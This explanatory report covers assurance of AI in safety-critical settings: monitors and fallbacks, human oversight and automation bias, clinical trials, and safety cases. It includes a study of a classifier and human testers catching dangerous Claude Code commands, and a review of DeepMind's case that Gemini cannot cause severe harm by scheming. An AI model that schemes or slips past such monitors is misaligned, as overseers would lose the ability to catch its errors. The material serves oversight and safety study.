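| Health | Signs of uncertainty inside the AI component | It usually relies on the AI component's own signals, and a confidence value is not a probability |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within bounds known to be safe | Nobody can list every wrong output |

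A monitor can also hand control to a simpler system. Suppose the driverless shuttle travels at 10 metres a second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 17.5 metres to stop:

10 × 0.5 + 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 17.5

A basic controller can apply the brakes whenever something is less than 17.5 metres ahead, whatever route the AI has planned. Engineers can verify this controller thoroughly because it depends on only a few numbers.

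Every monitor needs a fallback for when it detects a problem. A train can usually stop, but an airliner in flight can't, and a ventilator can't simply switch off. In San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars created a hazard by stopping at the same time. Adelard points out that conventional software can rarely take over a task that needed AI in the first place, so the fallback is often a person.

Adelard also separates the conditions in which a system is safe from those in which it is effective. A robot that sorts waste drums behind a fence may fail to recognise the drums in dim light, which makes it ineffective but still safe. With a heavier drum, it may work well at first but then topple over, which is unsafe. Normal operation should stay within both sets of conditions, and a monitor should step in when the robot leaves either. For AI, it is hard to define the conditions in which the system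 is effective because performance can drop suddenly between similar inputs.

### Keeping trust out of the AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should design a system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the AI part. Under this approach, which they call the dependability perspective, conventional components, which engineers can fully understand, prevent the AI's mistakes from causing harm. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They expect real systems to combine the two, and compare their approach to how engineers have long used bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical products.

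The argument is attractive because it reduces testing. Suppose the shuttle's AI plans a dangerous manoeuvre at most once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses at most one in 10,000 of those. The shuttle then carries out a dangerous manoeuvre at most once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, 3,000 failure-free hours support the claim about the AI, and 30,000 trials without a miss support the claim about the guard. Testing the complete shuttle as a black box would take 30 million failure-free hours.

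However, the 30,000 trials have to resemble the manoeuvres that the AI would get wrong. A guard that catches every sudden acceleration in a simulator may still miss a slow drift towards a cyclist. Doubts about the two claims can also add up, as they do after a software update, so confidence in the combined figure is lower than in either part.

The guard also needs information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is difficult to get without AI, since a self-driving car needs machine learning to recognise other road users. If the guard uses the same camera and a similar model, it may miss the same pedestrian the AI misses. They suggest reducing this risk with different kinds of sensors and models, several layers of protection, and very narrow operating limits for each perception component. The last layer should be a conventional guard. For example, the braking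 controller needs only the distance to an obstacle, which a laser sensor can measure without recognising the obstacle.

Guards help less when every component works as designed but the combination is dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby count the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down, among such failures. A guard that can take control adds another component that may interact badly with the rest.

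### What a simple monitor gets wrong

A monitor simple enough to verify may block useful actions or miss subtle errors, and often does both. Suppose a hospital's software blocks any dose of a drug above 10 mg. A few adults need 12 mg, so the software stops their treatment until someone overrides it. But it lets through an 8 mg dose for a child who should get 0.8 mg.

Raising the limit would help those adults but would let more overdoses through. A limit based on body weight would catch the child's overdose, but the monitor would then depend on the weight in the patient's record. If the AI used the same record and the weight was wrong, both would fail together.

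The trade-off is much less severe when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Adelard gives the example of AI that proposes engineering designs, which conventional software evaluates. Even if 99 designs in 100 are bad, the AI is useful as long as the software identifies the good one. Summarising medical notes lacks this advantage, because checking that nothing is missing takes almost as much work as writing the summary.

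Using a second AI model to check the first does not reliably catch missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than false statements. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and votes over several answers. Each changed how often the checker flagged a problem, but none made it good enough at telling complete notes from incomplete ones.

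The same study cites an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors, which suggests that adding a doctor's review may leave most errors in place. The doctors' task differed from the AI models', so the results do not show that doctors are better checkers.

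### People as the check

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation. Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, but warns that it may not suit fast or high-volume work.

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and stop it before it does harm. Adelard notes that a wrong but plausible output may give no visible sign of a fault. A human check can fail even on a simple question, as when a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

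*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work but only 29.6 per cent of the other's. At three minutes per review and 1,000 tasks a day, reviewing would take about 20 hours of staff time a day for the first system and 15 for the second. A deployer who compared only the systems' accuracy would have missed this difference.

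Supervisors find it harder to stay attentive when a system is reliable, because its mistakes are rare. A person who reviews 50 outputs a day from a system that fails once in 1,000 will encounter a mistake about once in 20 working days. For every other output, approving it without looking gives the same result as checking it carefully.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

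| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating 54.5 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong, three times as often as when it was right. A hospital that used their ordinary error rate of about 18 per cent in the two-check formula would badly overestimate the protection these radiologists provide. The exact figures may not apply to real screening, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made them wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

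### Experiments with language models

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors whose GPT-4o advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

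A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

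The traffic light is an AI check that shows a person where to look, and the result is encouraging. But planted errors may be easier for other models to recognise than ChatGPT's own mistakes. If all four models share a false belief, the light will be green and the doctor will get no warning. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations from the AI do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

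Unusually, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how often a person and an automatic check failed on the same case. In the study, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during a coding session. At one point the software replaced a normal request with a clearly dangerous command. An AI classifier also judged each of these commands.

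| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers caught only six, or 5 per cent. Adding a human review after the classifier would have reduced the share of uncaught dangerous commands only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. If the testers had caught their usual 13.6 per cent of those 116, the share would have fallen to 9.5 per cent. Human review would have added little mainly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands overall, but also because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier.

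Fatigue seems to have played a part. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. However, they worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the study to support a change to its product. An engineer responsible for a hospital's live database might be more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier's miss rate of 11 per cent would also fall just short of SIL 1, which allows at most one miss in ten.

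People do not always copy what an AI model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and found no detectable difference in history-taking, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, which is the number needed for the two-check formula.

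### The MASAI mammography trial

The best evidence that AI and human readers can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists based on a risk score and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

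The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one after screening has failed to find them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January 2026:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
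| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, but its headline gets the interval-cancer result wrong. A press release carried by ecancer makes the opposite mistake, presenting the result as a 12 per cent reduction when the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more, as it was designed to do. The share of cancers found at screening rose significantly in statistical terms.

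The trial's design avoids having to estimate how often the AI and the radiologists fail together, because a cancer that both missed counted against the AI group if it was diagnosed in the next two years. But the trial tested the whole arrangement, so it does not show whether the risk scores or the marks on the images made the difference. It also took place in one country's screening programme, and the reported results do not cover deaths or how well the radiologists would read without AI after years of using it.

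### Does AI make doctors worse without it?

If supervisors lose their skills, they will catch fewer of the AI's mistakes and be less able to take over when it is unavailable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish clinics (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The clinics had introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, but used it only on some days.

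Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the rate was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the rate before its introduction.

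The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study cannot establish that AI caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose 74 per cent, from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The fall was also largest at the clinics with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. Reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) adds that the detection rates were low by American standards, so the finding may not apply in the United States.

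The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline. It analysed 4,712 patients examined from 2021 to 2023, half of them without AI. Doctors with high detection rates maintained them when working without the software, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it was also observational and covered a single hospital.

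In a much larger American study, adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at veterans' hospitals that received AI devices and fell slightly at those that did not (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). This shows a benefit from having the devices, but it does not show how the same doctors would perform if the devices broke down.

Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven in colonoscopy. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent it. A hospital can at least measure it by continuing to do some examinations without AI and tracking the results.

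### The Minab school strike

Armed forces and their suppliers often respond to concerns about AI in targeting by saying that a human makes the final decision. A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, is a hard case for that answer. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

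Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from the press. In September 2026, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the site as a target. Erfan's (2026) headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than this evidence. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

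Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

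The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the US military has not formally acknowledged responsibility. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

Even if a person did approve the strike, their authority to stop it doesn't tell us how likely they were to notice the mistake. The public record does not show what the person saw or how long they had. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Many teams can work at the same time, so this average is not the time spent on each target, but reviewing every target carefully would have required more than 1,000 reviews in one day.

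If the press accounts are right about the outdated intelligence, more time by itself might not have helped. An officer who compared Maven's recommendation with the same old records and images would have found that they agreed. To catch the mistake, the officer would have needed different evidence, such as a recent photograph showing children in the playground. Central Command's new AI checks can likewise catch an outdated record only if they draw on newer information.

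## The assurance case: arguing from evidence to a claim of safety

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. A deployer needs one to explain why test results, operating limits and a supervisor together make the system acceptable. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle between its station and its hospital. A test report records that the shuttle made 3,000 trips without a collision. A certificate shows that an authority approved it, often without giving the reasons. A compliance checklist shows that the company followed certain rules, such as inspecting the brakes every month, but it can't cover a hazard that the people who wrote the rules never thought of. An assurance case can draw on all three documents and adds the reasoning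 that connects them to this route. A reader can then see, for example, that all 3,000 trips took place in summer and that nothing in the argument covers ice.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The offshore oil industry followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators now have to show that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), according to slides from the consultancy NCC Group (2026). This British legal standard requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

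### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this ladder will hold a person weighing 100 kg". The evidence might be a test in which a ladder held 150 kg. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, which here is that the tested ladder was the same model and the load was on its weakest rung. An assumption is something taken as true in the argument, such as that the user will stand the ladder on level ground.

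A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, for instance that a ladder of this model broke under 80 kg last year. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If the tested ladder was new and this one has stood outdoors for ten years, it may still hold 100 kg, but the test is no longer a good reason to think so.

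Hawkins also recommends separating arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. The ladder holding 150 kg is part of the risk argument, while the laboratory's calibration of its scales belongs in the confidence argument because it is a reason to trust the test. Mixing the two tends to produce long documents in which readers can't find the main argument.

### A small case for an inspection tool

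*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a suitable candidate for an assurance case. The report covers trial discussions between ONR, the British nuclear regulator, and industry. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are considering AI that reads X-ray films of welds, where a missed defect could let radioactive material leak. At present a radiographer reads the films. Under the proposal, AI would read them first, and the radiographer would review every film in which it found a defect that needs action, but only occasional samples of those it cleared. The estimated saving is about £20 million on a typical new power station.

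The target is to detect 90 per cent of the defects that need action, with 95 per cent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. The rest of the case below is invented. Its main claim is that version 1 of the tool is acceptable for the first reading of films of steel pipe welds at one site.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 90 per cent of serious defects. | It flagged 290 of 300 films that showed one. |
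| A radiographer reads every flagged film. | The working procedure, the staffing plan and monthly logs |
| Few missed defects will cause a leak, because engineers pressure-test every pipe before use. | Pressure tests on pipes with known defects |
| Staff will notice if the tool gets worse. | A plan to reread a tenth of the cleared films |

The argument is that a leak requires several things to go wrong. Suppose one weld in 100 has a serious defect, the tool misses one in ten of those, and the pressure test misses one in ten of the defects the tool missed. If radiographers confirm every defect the tool flags, one weld in 10,000 goes into service with a serious defect (1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10). The site has to argue that this rate is tolerable and no higher than with its present method. The case also depends on the site's films resembling the test films.

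It matters which claim each piece of evidence supports. Rereading a tenth of the cleared films would catch only about a tenth of the missed defects, so it adds little protection for any one weld. But over several months it can show whether the tool is missing more than it used to.

**Finding a defeater.** According to ONR's report, the developers trained and tested their models on images of each type of defect, with no normal images in either set. A tool that flagged every film would get a perfect score on this test, so the result of 290 out of 300 does not show that the tool can tell a defective weld from a sound one.

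A tool that flags every film would miss no defects, but it would leave radiographers to review every film, and they would soon ask for a higher threshold. At that threshold the tool would miss more defects, so the old detection figure would no longer apply.

To answer the objection, the team collects 2,000 films of sound welds and finds that the tool flags 40 per cent of them. It raises the threshold until the tool flags only 5 per cent, then repeats the detection test at that setting on 300 defective films that are new to the tool. The tool flags 287, which supports a detection rate of at least 93 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The team adds the threshold to the claim and keeps the objection and its answer together in the case, so that anyone who later wants to change the threshold can see what depends on it.

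ONR notes that real defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high, so developers may need artificial images or data from other applications. If some of the 300 test films were artificial, a reviewer should ask whether real defects are harder to see than artificial ones.

### Trusting the component or protecting the system

An assurance case can argue that the AI component is dependable, or that the whole system stays safe when the component errs. In the weld example, the detection claim is about the component, and the pressure test protects the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts from the principle that safety is a property of a system in its environment, because that is where the harm happens. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

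Adelard sets out three claims that a case for the whole system might make:

- **The AI's errors are harmless.** For example, the AI adjusts a pump within a range where every setting is safe.
- **Something else stops the errors from causing harm.** The pressure test does this for some missed weld defects.
- **The errors may cause harm, but the AI prevents more.** A robot that occasionally drops a waste drum may still reduce the total risk if it keeps workers away from radiation.

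To justify using AI, the operator has to show that it is better than the alternatives, as well as that its errors are harmless. Adelard points out that if errors are harmless, a random number generator would be just as safe.

Adelard considers it "very unlikely to be feasible" to build enough confidence in the AI component alone. Its argument combines the difficulties that trained models cause for conventional safety engineering:

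1. Engineers have no full description of correct behaviour, so they can't list every possible failure.
2. They can't trace requirements through a trained model as they can through code.
3. Good development practice doesn't make up for this, because it works largely by removing faults at each stage, which is rarely possible in a trained model.
4. Testing doesn't either, because a model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs.
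5. Nor does repair, because each correction can create new errors elsewhere.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently reach the reliability of conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications.

The premise about testing is the most open to challenge. Because the model's output can change abruptly, engineers cannot guarantee the result for a particular untested input, but they can still make a statistical claim. If the test films are a random sample of the films the tool will read, the failure rate on the test is a fair estimate of the failure rate in use, however irregular the model is. A modest target can be supported by a short test. For example, 29 detections in a row support a detection rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

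The best reply to Adelard is therefore that some AI components have a narrow task and a modest target. ONR makes part of this argument. It finds a model trained on labelled examples for one task easier to validate than generative AI with many uses, because a person can look at the film and check the answer. It sees no fundamental reason why the proposals it examined would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it says this is not a formal regulatory position.

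This reply works for the weld tool only because other safeguards allow a modest target. If a missed defect led directly to a serious leak, 90 per cent would be far too low. ONR's other main example, waste management, includes AI that picks out certain items of nuclear waste with a detection performance of about 80 per cent. The existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place, and the operators want to maintain that record. An argument about the AI alone could not support a claim that no items will go to the wrong place. A separate gamma detector will check the items that the AI identifies, but the case also needs an argument about the items it misses.

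Arguments about the whole system have a weakness too, since engineers who can't list the AI's possible failures can't be sure that their safeguards cover them all. The problem is smaller when the AI has few possible outputs, as with the weld tool, which can only wrongly flag a film or wrongly clear it. An agent that plans its own actions can fail in ways nobody has listed.

### Frameworks and templates for AI

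In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for the US Defense Department, where several of them work. The main claim for every system would be that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. This claim covers usefulness as well as safety, so a tool meant to warn mechanics of worn helicopter parts would not satisfy the claim if it never gave a warning, even if the mechanics' own inspections kept everyone safe.

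The process has three phases. In the first, the developers describe the system and its scope, divide the main claim into smaller ones, and agree on what evidence is needed and who will accept it. In the second, they assess the system, fix problems and assess it again until the people responsible accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, staff monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. The assurance holds only while the system stays within its scope.

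Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because separate reviews can miss a danger that falls between them. For example, security testers may look for familiar software weaknesses in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and both may miss that a printed pattern placed in front of the camera can make the robot move dangerously. A shared case should also save time, since each office can reuse the others' evidence, and faster adoption is one of the framework's stated aims.

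The framework does not set acceptable levels of risk, choose assessment methods or assign responsibilities. Kapusta and colleagues say it needs more detail before programmes can apply it. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence and accept the case, so two programmes could give the same label to systems with very different risks.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gives more detailed guidance. It provides reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, including some for problems that older safety cases rarely had to address. Developers may discover what a model can do only after training it, an outside supplier may update the model without the deployer's agreement, or there may be no agreed correct answer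 to test against. In the last case, the argument often becomes a comparison with existing practice. The paper applies its approach to an AI tool that evaluates government tenders. A department might argue that such a tool is no worse than its staff, but this is reassuring only if someone has measured how often the staff get it wrong.

Feakins and colleagues are concerned more with what developers have left out of AI safety cases than with what is new in AI. They found that most safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In established industries, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engineering, where safety depends on decisions made throughout development as well as on successful test flights. They also criticise a published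 template on cyberattacks for putting evidence directly under a claim, with no argument to connect them.

The two papers are compatible. Teams have lacked a template for comparing AI with human staff, and they can start using this one at the design stage. But a team may fill in every box and mistake the completed form for an argument.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, reports that the aircraft had a safety case. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

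Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and later became a judge, described the failings again in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The safety case left 40 per cent of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base had no part in preparing the case, and few knew it existed.

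Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him attributing the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Its early record was a poor guide to its later safety because the aircraft were ageing, maintenance was getting harder and the air force was using them more heavily.

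Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the best-known critic of safety cases on this ground. According to Hawkins, she objects that people writing a safety case presume from the start that the system is safe, often write the case too late to change the design, and treat it as paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

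The bias can spread to the regulator. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that regulators who read an applicant's argument may adopt the applicant's thinking instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same problem. The question is fair, but aviation is an imperfect test of Leveson's view because its rules fix much of what applicants must show, such as that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Applicants therefore have less room to choose favourable evidence.

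Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the objection that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Haddon-Cave also thinks the method is worth keeping, and calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that operators and maintenance staff help write them, and that the armed forces rename them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the system is safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases.

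### Three ways to counter the bias

Hawkins proposes that people writing an assurance case search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong, while they build it. His example is an insulin pump, with "adequately safe for routine use" as the main claim. The writers first divide this into claims about three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before adding more detail, they look for reasons that step might be wrong, such as a hazard missing from the list, and they repeat the search at every level. The example shows how the method works but does not measure how many mistakes it would catch, and people who want the pump approved may still search half-heartedly.

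An independent challenger has less reason to accept a weak argument. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough. The challenger needs time, access to the evidence and the authority to reject the case.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes the challenge more systematic. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Authors record each defeater and either answer it or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers may also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is not acceptable.

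The method also involves checking whether a piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A tool that recognised defects would probably pass the first weld test, but so would a tool that flagged every film, so a pass does not show which kind of tool was tested. Adding films of sound welds makes the test informative, because a tool that flagged every film would wrongly flag those too.

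Some researchers calculate a numerical confidence for the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that such calculations are trustworthy in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible result instead of an experiment.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that causing such harm this way would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, an understanding of the model's own circumstances, and that the model did not have both.

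Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, but much of what established industries expect was missing or unclear:

| Expected content | Gap in the published case |
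|---|---|
| Purpose | It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. |
| Harm covered | DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say whether harm from mistakes or human misuse counted. |
| System | The "AI model" could be the language model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. |
| Environment | "Internal deployment" could mean a few teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. |
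| Period of validity | DeepMind did not explain what behaviour would make the case invalid. |
| Hazard analysis | DeepMind published no list of hazards with the safety requirements that follow from them. |
| Remaining doubts | DeepMind listed several defeaters but did not estimate the risk they left or explain why it was acceptable. |

These gaps affect what the conclusion means. A model that may be harmless when it can only answer questions could do great damage if it could change the software behind Google's search engine. The period of validity matters because the case rests on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve. Situational awareness, for example, makes a product more useful, so ordinary progress could make the argument out of date.

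The missing hazard analysis may be the most serious gap. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. Barrett and colleagues gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market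 in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

The CrowdStrike failure is a strong rebuttal because it shows that one bad change can pass ordinary controls and do enormous damage without any stealth. Knight Capital is a weaker example. The reviewers' own threshold for severe harm was $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths, and Knight lost less than half that amount of money. Both incidents were accidents, so they do not show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose and escape detection, but they are reason enough for DeepMind to have supported its premise with more than a short comparison with human employees.

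The review has limits. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. DeepMind may have some of the missing analysis internally. Bloomfield helped to devise Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of that method. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

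The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so they spent much of their time reconstructing information missing from the case, including a description of the system and the ways it might cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for that information before continuing.

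## Documentation, change control and independent assessment

A hospital that buys an AI tool has the same difficulty as DeepMind's reviewers if the supplier does not document what the tool is for and how the supplier tested it. The hospital should get this information before it signs the contract, while it can still refuse to buy.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results for different groups and conditions. Developers of large general-purpose models now publish longer documents called system cards.

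### What a deployer needs in writing

The table compares two invented documents for the same tool, which looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

| Item | Specific entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Moves adult X-rays that may show a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue | Supports radiologists in chest imaging |
| Excluded uses | Patients under 18; clearing any X-ray without a radiologist | Does not replace clinical judgement |
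| Operating limits | Fixed X-ray machines of makes A and B | Works with leading equipment |
| Test design | 1,280 films from three hospitals, none used in training; two radiologists agreed each answer | Extensively validated |
| Results by condition | Found 192 of 200 collapsed lungs on fixed machines and 60 of 80 on portable ones; wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 other films | Finds 90% of collapsed lungs |
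| Known failures | Misses small collapses at the top of the lung; mistakes skin folds for collapses | May occasionally make errors |
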